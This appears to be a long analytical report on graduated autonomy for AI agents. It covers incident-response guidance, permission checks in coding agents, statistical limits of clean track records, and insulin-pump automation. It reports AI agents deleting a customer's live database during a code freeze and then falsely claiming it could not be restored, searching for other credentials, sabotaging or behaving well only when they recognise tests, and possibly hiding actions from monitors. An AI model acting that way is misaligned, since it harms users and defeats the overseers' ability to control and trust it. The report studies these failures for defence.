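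The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second. The first must be able to write something the second reads, or the two must be able to exchange messages. Their relevant permissions must also be far enough apart to meet a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything the agents it can reach by following the arrows can do.

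A system then has to meet three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a fixed distance, someone must have explicitly authorised every arrow, and no agents may form a dangerous combination. A combination is dangerous if it joins areas the company wants to keep separate, if a gatekeeper can influence the agent whose access it controls, or if that agent can influence the gatekeeper.

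In one pair of agents in Parisel's worked example, a requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue, and a deciding agent reads it and decides whether to release something to the requester. The requester's own permissions span 0.055 and the decider's span 0.219, both well below the limit of 0.5, so each agent looks acceptable by itself. But the requester supplies the evidence for a decision about its own access. Having several other agents approve the procurement agent's payments has the same flaw if they all read a file that the procurement agent wrote.

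The method can miss pairs of agents that work only within finance, which matters for this agent. In the example, the threshold for drawing an arrow is 0.219, the distance between finance and engineering. If all the permissions of two agents lie within finance, the distance between them can't exceed 0.0625, even at the highest sensitivity. The method draws no arrow between them and never tests them as a pair, so it could miss the agents that register and pay suppliers. A lower threshold would catch them but would also produce more arrows for somebody to examine and authorise.

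Parisel lists further limits. The distance does not depend on what an agent does to a resource, so reading a file and deleting it count the same. The model covers the confidentiality and integrity of data but not physical safety, and it does not represent the order of events. The example is invented, and he presents the method as a screening tool. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a set of agents is safe.

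The analysis is still useful for graduated autonomy, because widening one agent's access also widens the effective autonomy of every agent that can influence it. If the company lets the paying agent handle larger invoices, the agent that registers suppliers also becomes more dangerous, even though its own permissions haven't changed. Parisel would repeat the analysis whenever permissions change.

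### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during "super intelligence" training and evaluation. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they can also apply to those that deploy such agents.

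According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

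In a control incident, the AI system causes the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, contact with outsiders and control of physical equipment.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The theft in the procurement scenario is not a control incident, because an attacker directed it. If the same agent tried to meet a delivery target by paying a supplier without approval, that would be a control incident, provided the action was significant.

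### The five stages and the conditions for restarting

The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the first stage, operators limit access and network connections, build ways to stop agents quickly and assess the risks before a run begins. They should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This assumption is more pessimistic than the one most companies make about their software, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports it.

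To detect trouble, operators define each agent's boundaries and monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. They also place canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. Operators should test the monitors as well, because an agent's output could contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators may use AI for this testing only if an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

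When an incident occurs, operators should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials the agents obtained. They should preserve the evidence, including actions that the controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. METR's investigators could not make such cross-checks at OpenAI, where they relied on one of the two models they were investigating.

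Reporting is part of every stage. Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if those systems were only a way to reach another target. They should also make any reports the law requires, and voluntarily share near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

The National Law Review gives the conditions for restarting agents. Before a restart, the operator should have:

- rebuilt the model, its software and its environment from verified versions
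- patched or reported the flaws the agent exploited
- tested that the monitors, logs, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work
- verified that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- recorded the decision and the remaining risk it accepts

Senior leaders must also judge the risk acceptable, though no maximum is set. These conditions are more concrete than anything in the May guidance about widening access, and an outsider could check whether a company had met most of them.

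A replay, like those OpenAI ran for its long-horizon model, mainly tests whether the last failure has been fixed. Most of the conditions for a restart also concern the agent's surroundings, and the operator does not have to show that the agent would no longer attempt the same thing. Incidents during training are a partial exception, because the recovery must neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. If training punished a model only when a monitor caught it, for example, the model might learn to avoid the monitor. Meeting the conditions supports restoring a deployed agent's previous access at most, so a successful restart is not a reason to grant more.

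### Outside victims, identity records and manipulated agents

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices are written for the wrong readers. Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or evaluation. About half reached outside parties, including Hugging Face, and he says none of those parties was training or evaluating such an agent at the time.

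The practices tell developers to notify victims, but notification can come too late for a victim to investigate. He reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. A victim that keeps its logs for 90 days, which he calls typical, would have had six days left to save the evidence. His advice to keep logs longer and make sure developers know whom to contact is sensible even for companies that don't use agents.

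He also objects that the layers to monitor leave out identity, meaning the records of which account or access token performed each action. The system the agent acts on often writes these records, rather than the agent itself. An article sponsored by another security vendor, the identity company BeyondTrust, takes almost the opposite view. According to Lebanon24's summary of it, *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the practices are strongest on identity, although they rarely use the word. Both views are partly right, because the practices cover limiting and cancelling credentials, but their list of what to monitor leaves out the accounts through which a deployed agent works. Both companies sell products for this problem.

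The two vendors agree that leaving manipulated agents out of the definition is a weakness. BeyondTrust argues that when an incident begins, nobody knows why the agent is acting as it is, and investigators have only its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. In the procurement scenario, these would look much the same whether an attacker or the agent itself had chosen the payments. Eurasia Review defends the distinction by arguing that different causes may need different investigations. That is true later, when the company has to decide whether to repair a tool or replace a model. In the first hour, it should stop the agent, cancel its credentials and save the logs, whatever the cause.

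NIST's published plans offer a partial answer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its main incident-response guide and write guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents. The update may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, which would cover both manipulated agents and agents that act without instructions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that participants in a NIST workshop in May asked for better control of the accounts and credentials that agents use. They also pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services. NIST therefore knew about the identity problem months before the vendors raised it, but companies that deploy agents still have to wait for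 the guidance.

Eurasia Review identifies another gap, the lack of a common international record of near-misses. It describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary products. A company that counted only losses would still have learned nothing from those ten runs. Near-misses are probably more common than losses, so they could give the company an earlier reason to withdraw access.

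### Low-risk advice and high-risk use

Until NIST publishes further guidance, the May document is the main official advice for organisations that deploy agents. Its strictest recommendation is to use agents "only" for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin it by noting that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities.

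Some of that use may be consistent with the advice. For example, an agent that formats maintenance reports at a power station does low-risk work in a critical sector. Using agents to support mission-critical capabilities is harder to reconcile with the advice. The agencies give no figures and name no systems, so readers cannot tell how much of the use goes beyond their limit. The NSA encourages organisations that already use agents, including those in defence, to adopt the recommended protections, and does not tell them to stop.

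The agencies are also inconsistent about whether the limit is permanent. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. TechInformed reads the guidance as advice to start with such tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. If the limit is permanent, the procurement agent can gain independence in drafting orders but can never approve a payment, whereas the looser reading would allow it to approve payments once there is enough evidence.

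The looser reading fits the rest of the document better. The document calls for human approval of high-stakes actions and special credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never performed them. The agencies also say they are cautious because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, which suggests they expect the limit to change. But they do not say what would count as mature, so a company that goes beyond low-risk tasks today has to justify that decision itself.

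The advice helps operators of critical systems less than it helps companies with a procurement agent. The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. That works for an invoice, which can wait, but some equipment has to keep running while the person decides. For industrial plant, the agencies refer operators to separate CISA guidance.

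## Coding agents and what a clean record proves

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software for its user. It can edit files, run commands and install packages, and some users also connect it to a company's live systems. Official advice is for organisations to widen an agent's access as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Programmers face a small version of this decision whenever a coding agent asks permission to run a command, and they mostly decide by habit.

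### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest come from products that other companies built on Claude, where they could examine only individual actions.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

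Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

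The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who kept using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and people who were disappointed with the agent may have stopped using it.

The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The length rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of the increase. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. That is a reasonable claim about finishing tasks, but it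 is not evidence that models would be safe with wider access, because an agent can get better at its work without becoming less likely to delete the wrong thing.

The researchers sampled 998,481 actions from other companies' products, nearly half of them in software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human involved. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes in complex work are usually harder to spot.

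These figures cover only one developer's models. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. In validation tests, Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. Software is unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Hospitals and law firms have no equally easy way to check an agent's work, so they have less reason to trust one as quickly.

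### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them, a pattern security staff call approval fatigue.

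Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in a coding agent's permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers working on a practice project. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

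The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6% may underestimate the rate for an engineer working on a live system. The decline within a session is more worrying, because people also get tired of clicking through permission requests on real projects. Many users have also stopped answering requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

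A history of approvals is therefore poor evidence for widening an agent's access. Each approval records only that someone clicked, so an operator can't tell from a log of 500 approved commands whether the commands were safe or whether anyone would have stopped an unsafe one.

### An automatic check on each action

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing those inside the project need no check. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go first to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again with written reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

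The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot use explanations to justify a dangerous command to the checker, and an instruction planted in a web page does not reach the checker. Withholding this material also removes some context, so if the agent cancels job "abc123", the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

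When the check blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

The check mainly targets agents that do too much while trying to help. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague, and tried to delete it. In another, an agent that could not log in began searching for other credentials.

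Its measured reliability depends heavily on the test:

| What the check faced | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic staff had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the check | 7% |
| 720 prompt-injection attempts by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | 0% (attacks that succeeded) |

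The rows are not a ranking, because the tests involve different dangers and the check changed between them. The highest miss rate comes from the only row based on real incidents, but it is also the least precise, since nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

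Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison leaves out every session that was not flagged, so it gives no overall rate of harm for either mode. Users may also choose manual approval for their most delicate work, which could explain some of the difference.

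In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. The company gains when its agents run longer, but the tester study supports its claim that the check beats a typical user who clicks through requests. The study does not show that the check can replace a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

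### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

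Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the order to the agent in capital letters, but no technical control enforced it. The project used one database for both experiments and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent needed write access to that database to build anything, and the same access let it delete the customer records.

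The agent then said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Many reports repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own motives is no more reliable than its claim that the data could not be restored. An operator needs logs and a tested restore procedure that do not depend on what the agent reports.

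Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new limits within days:

- separate databases for development and live data, with the agent confined to the first
- a better system for restoring a project
- a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing
- access for the agent to Replit's own documentation, so that it would know about the restore function

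The separation began as a trial version and was to reach all users within weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Under the current rules in Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. For most applications it can read the data, but only through a read-only copy.

The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the application can remove that column from the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could destroy data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval. The final check therefore depends on a user who may be tired, though one specific warning at publication is much easier to take seriously than one of many routine requests. SaaStr's remaining complaint is that the planning mode still does not enforce a code freeze.

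Separating the databases limited the damage the agent could do to some test data, instead of all the live data, even if it made errors just as often.

### The 3/n bound

Before the deletion, Lemkin had worked with the agent for over 100 hours without losing a database. Simple statistics can show that this record guaranteed little.

Suppose each action has the same chance p of a failure, and that failures are independent. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

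(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean actions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A rate that high would mean 30 failures in the next 10,000 actions. If each of Lemkin's 100 hours counts as one trial, the bound is 3% an hour, or one deletion every 33 hours.

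The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 clean actions would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record alone is not enough to tell a nearly perfect agent from one that fails once in 400 actions.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. An agent with one failure would need about 1,580 actions in total, instead of 1,000, to get back to a bound of 0.3%. That is a modest statistical setback. What the failure reveals, such as a permission nobody knew the agent had, is usually a better reason to withdraw access.

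The agent that handled supplier accounts in the earlier example took 20,000 actions a month. For that agent, the bound works out as follows:

| Bound on the failure rate | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 12.5 years |

The example assumed that one action in 100,000 was harmful. Showing that an agent's rate is no higher than this would take 15 months without a harmful action, and an agent with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even an agent with a tenth of that rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A company that insists on this kind of proof will therefore reject many good agents.

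### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered software for uses such as aircraft control, where a typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even establishing a rate of one failure in 100 million hours takes more than 100 million hours of testing.

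Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later repair takes longer to find and improves the software less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment and estimated that, for one program, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

A developer can build a track record faster for AI agents than for aircraft software because it can run so many agents at once. If 10,000 customers each had an agent taking 20,000 actions a month, the agents would together take three million actions in about 11 hours. But that pooled record describes the average customer, and a bank with unusual software cannot assume it applies to its own systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's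 reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

They also ask how long a clean run is likely to continue. For an observer who begins with almost no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that very high confidence requires starting with strong and justified beliefs about the system, because a feasible test adds so little. Such beliefs may be justified for a simple, well-understood design, but they are much harder to defend for a language model, because nobody can trace its behaviour to a design in the same way.

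Multiplying the failure rates of several components can also underestimate how often they fail together, because their failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each output. If each fails once in a million times and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

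The same caution applies to AI checkers, because they may make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent. But if both misread "clean up" as permission to delete, the second will catch few of the deletions that the first misses.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after about 20 years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the tests had become more important, such as whether the software that checks the results can be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and that they had not set a fixed number. AI agents present much the same problem, because a developer can easily simulate three million invoices but will find it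 much harder to show that they resemble the ones that will cause trouble.

### When past actions do not represent future ones

The 3/n bound applies only if future actions resemble past ones, so it doesn't hold for new kinds of task. If an agent has a clean record of 1,000 actions, 990 on invoices and ten on contracts, the invoices are weak evidence of how it will handle contracts. Based on the ten contract actions alone, the upper bound on its failure rate for contracts is about 26%. (The 3/n approximation gives 30% because it is crude for such small numbers.)

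Higher stakes also require more evidence. If an agent moves from $1,000 orders to $100,000 payments, its failure rate must fall to one-hundredth of what it was to keep the expected loss per action the same. To show that it has, the company needs 100 times as many clean actions, and those actions must be payments, which it has not yet let the agent make.

A clean record is weaker evidence once the model changes, even if the tasks stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and they see no way to regain confidence except to run the changed software for a long time. An AI supplier's update replaces far more than a typical repair does. The supplier's past successes help a little. If an observer knows only that all n of a supplier's previous products met the required standard, the chance that the next one will too is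 (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models in a row, that chance is 86%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the new model as similar to the old ones.

A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If reviewers detect half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they detect only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, it rises to about 22/n, so 1,000 apparently clean actions would give a bound of only 2.2%. Planting errors in the reviewers' queue provides an estimate of the detection rate, which makes a clean record much more informative.

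Treating repeated trials as independent causes a similar error. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Claude consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the test amounts to 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4% rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent trials would give. The attackers had also tuned their scenarios to an older Claude model, so neither figure covers an attacker who adapts to the current one.

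### Evaluation awareness

Tests could provide the missing evidence about high-stakes behaviour, since researchers can simulate a million-dollar payment without risking real money. Evaluation awareness makes such tests less reliable, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 may have done in the blackmail scenario.

A clean record can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 high-stakes tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3%, not 0.3%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no bound.

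In practice, nobody knows the percentage. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test underestimates it, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. A model may also misbehave in a test it recognises, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage showed. A failure is therefore informative even when the model recognised the test, but a pass may show very little.

Ordinary work is real, so an operator does not have to make it look real. But most of it is low-stakes, and an agent that could tell low-stakes work from high-stakes work could misbehave only when the stakes were high, without needing to detect a test.

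### An agent that misbehaves only at high stakes

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is selective, meaning it behaves well when the stakes are low and misbehaves when they are high, and a 99% chance that it is sound. The company watches the agent handle 1,000 small orders without a failure.

Bayes' rule gives the revised suspicion. It compares how likely each kind of agent was to produce the evidence. For simplicity, assume that a sound agent makes no mistakes on small orders. Both kinds were then certain to produce a clean record:

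(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01

The company's suspicion stays at 1%, and it would still be 1% after a million small orders. But an agent that misbehaved in 1% of all actions, whatever the stakes, would have only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 orders cleanly. After 1,000 clean orders, the company's suspicion of it would fall from 1% to less than one in two million.

If sound agents sometimes make honest mistakes and selective ones are more careful, a clean record slightly raises the probability that an agent is selective. If a sound agent has a 90% chance of a clean record and a selective one has a 100% chance, that probability rises from 1% to 1.1%.

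An agent does not have to be cunning to fit this description. Almost all the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments were harmless when they faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, so an operator could have collected any number of clean runs from them under those conditions. The same could be true of a model that a supplier has tampered with.

High-stakes tests can reduce the suspicion that an agent is selective, depending on how many of them it recognises as tests. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a selective agent misbehaves in half of the high-stakes situations it believes are real, and that a sound agent always passes.

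| Evidence | Chance that a selective agent passes | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean small orders | 100% | 1% |
| 10 high-stakes tests, none recognised | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 high-stakes tests, each with an 80% chance of recognition | 35% | 0.35% |
| 10 high-stakes tests, all recognised | 100% | 1% |

Ten convincing tests provide better evidence here than a million small orders. Without such tests, the company can still limit its expected loss. Suppose there remains a 1% chance that the agent is selective, and that a selective agent would misdirect half of all $1 million payments. Letting the agent release one such payment then carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $5,000. Capping payments at $10,000 reduces this to $50, even without new evidence about the agent's character.

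### Tests, model internals and outside audits

Apollo Research made its tests more realistic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, waited for Anthropic to improve its automatic check, and then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but about half of the known weakness remained after an honest attempt to repair it. Because the exercise tested the check on recorded work, it revealed little about what the agent would do when the stakes were high.

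Inspecting a model's internal activity could help where its behaviour is uninformative. If an inspection detected 90% of selective agents and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones, a clean result would lower the company's suspicion from 1% to about 0.1%. A warning would raise it to only 15%, because sound agents are so much more common that most warnings would be false. Nobody has established such detection rates for agents in real use, and researchers would probably have to estimate them on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Operators can already use Anthropic's tool for translating internal activity into sentences to discount a test if the output suggests that the model silently recognised it, although the absence of such a sign does not prove that the model was fooled.

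An outside audit can show whether the record is complete. For example, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents at OpenAI hide their actions from monitoring. If an agent had used it, its log could have looked clean whatever the agent had done.

Audits also depend on what the developer permits, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. Anthropic commissioned the tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs and published the results itself. An auditor would provide stronger evidence if it could choose its own questions, keep its test cases secret and return unannounced after a model update. Testing after an update is particularly important because the old record then loses most of its value.

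## Life support and industrial plant

Long before coding agents existed, medical device regulators had to decide how far to trust software with a person's life. Automated insulin delivery is a useful example because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the software take over one function at a time, and much of the evidence is public.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a pump that delivers a slow background dose, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and, rarely, death. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A pump that stops for too long therefore endangers its wearer, whereas an agent that pays invoices can usually stop safely when something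 goes wrong.

These pumps run conventional control software, not language models. The software still has privileged access, since it can change the dose of a drug while the wearer is asleep.

### From alarms to automatic doses

At first the software only gave warnings. A continuous glucose monitor estimates glucose every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. The FDA approved one such monitor, the Dexcom STS, in March 2006, according to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA records. Later insulin pumps displayed the readings and sounded alarms, but the wearer still decided every dose.

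In 2008, a Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation trial randomly assigned 322 adults and children to use a continuous glucose monitor or continue with fingerprick tests alone for 26 weeks. In adults aged 25 and over, the monitors lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by roughly half a percentage point more than fingerprick tests alone. Younger people wore the monitors less often and showed no clear benefit.

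The next three steps were all pumps from the manufacturer Medtronic. Each reads a new glucose value from its sensor every five minutes.

| Approval | What the software may do | Main limit | If the sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors with alarms (2006) | Warn the wearer | No control over insulin | The wearer relies on fingerprick tests |
| MiniMed 530G (2013) | Stop basal insulin at a low reading | Insulin restarts after two hours | The pump may miss a low, or stop insulin when it should not |
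| MiniMed 670G (2016) | Raise, lower or stop basal insulin | The wearer decides every bolus | A fixed basal dose for up to 90 minutes, then manual control |
| MiniMed 780G (2023) | Adjust basal insulin and give correction boluses | Only for people who need 8 to 250 units a day | A fixed basal dose for up to 90 minutes, then manual control |

### The pump that could only stop

The wearer of a 530G chose a glucose threshold between 60 and 90 mg/dL. People with diabetes commonly aim for 70 to 180. When a reading fell to the threshold, the pump sounded a siren and stopped the insulin. The wearer could cancel the stop at any time. If nobody responded, insulin restarted after two hours, and the pump could not automatically stop it again for another four hours.

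The forced restart protects the wearer from a false low reading, which could otherwise leave them without insulin all night. But the pump also restarts when the reading was correct and the wearer is still unconscious.

Innolitics' *MINIMED 530G SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's summary, describes a study of 90 people in which a glucose sensor's readings differed from laboratory values by 13.6% on average, even with three or four calibrations a day. About 3% were wrong by more than 40% (or by more than 40 mg/dL, at low glucose levels), which would be about nine of the 288 readings taken each day. With a sensor like this, software that can only withhold insulin for a limited time is much safer than software that can add it.

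In the main trial of the stop function, 50 people exercised until their glucose fell, on separate visits with the function switched on and off. Staff got a usable observation period from 98 of 134 attempts. Stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body. Innolitics reports that the pump stopped insulin as intended, but that this made no statistically significant difference to how often staff had to end a session because of severe hypoglycaemia.

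The FDA approved the function only as a backup for people who cannot respond to the alarm, not as a treatment. The agency could also draw on some experience from Europe, where a similar pump had been on sale since May 2010. Better evidence came from ASPIRE In-Home, a randomised trial published in 2013 that followed 247 people for three months. Exposure to low glucose at night, measured by its depth and duration combined, was 37.5% lower with the function than without it, and average glucose did not worsen.

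### The pump that could add insulin

The 670G is a hybrid closed-loop system, meaning that the software acts on the sensor readings itself but the wearer still has to enter a dose at meals. The software normally aims for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. It may suggest a bolus to correct high glucose, but the wearer decides whether to take it. The software cannot take control until the wearer has used the pump manually for 48 hours.

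The insulin pump switches to a fixed basal dose if readings stop for more than five minutes, if the sensor disagrees with a fingerprick test, or if the software has been giving too much or too little insulin. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* explains that the pump bases this dose on the wearer's past insulin delivery and ignores current sensor readings. If nobody fixes the problem within 90 minutes, the pump returns to manual control. This fallback is one way to handle equipment that has to keep running while a person decides what to do.

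Medtronic enrolled 126 people aged 14 to 75 in the main trial at ten centres, and 123 completed it. After two weeks with the automatic functions off, they used the pump at home for three months. Nearly all of them also spent six days in a hotel, where they exercised for at least four hours a day and ate whatever they liked. According to Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, average HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, and the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 66.7% to 72.2%, about 80 minutes more a day.

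The trial had no control group and no statistical test that the pump had to pass. People in trials often take better care of themselves, so the pump may not have caused all of the improvement. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, but there were 24 cases of severe high glucose, 17 of them after the run-in period. Five of those came from a fault that drained the backup battery, which Medtronic corrected before approval. In one other case, the fixed fallback dose was too low to keep glucose normal.

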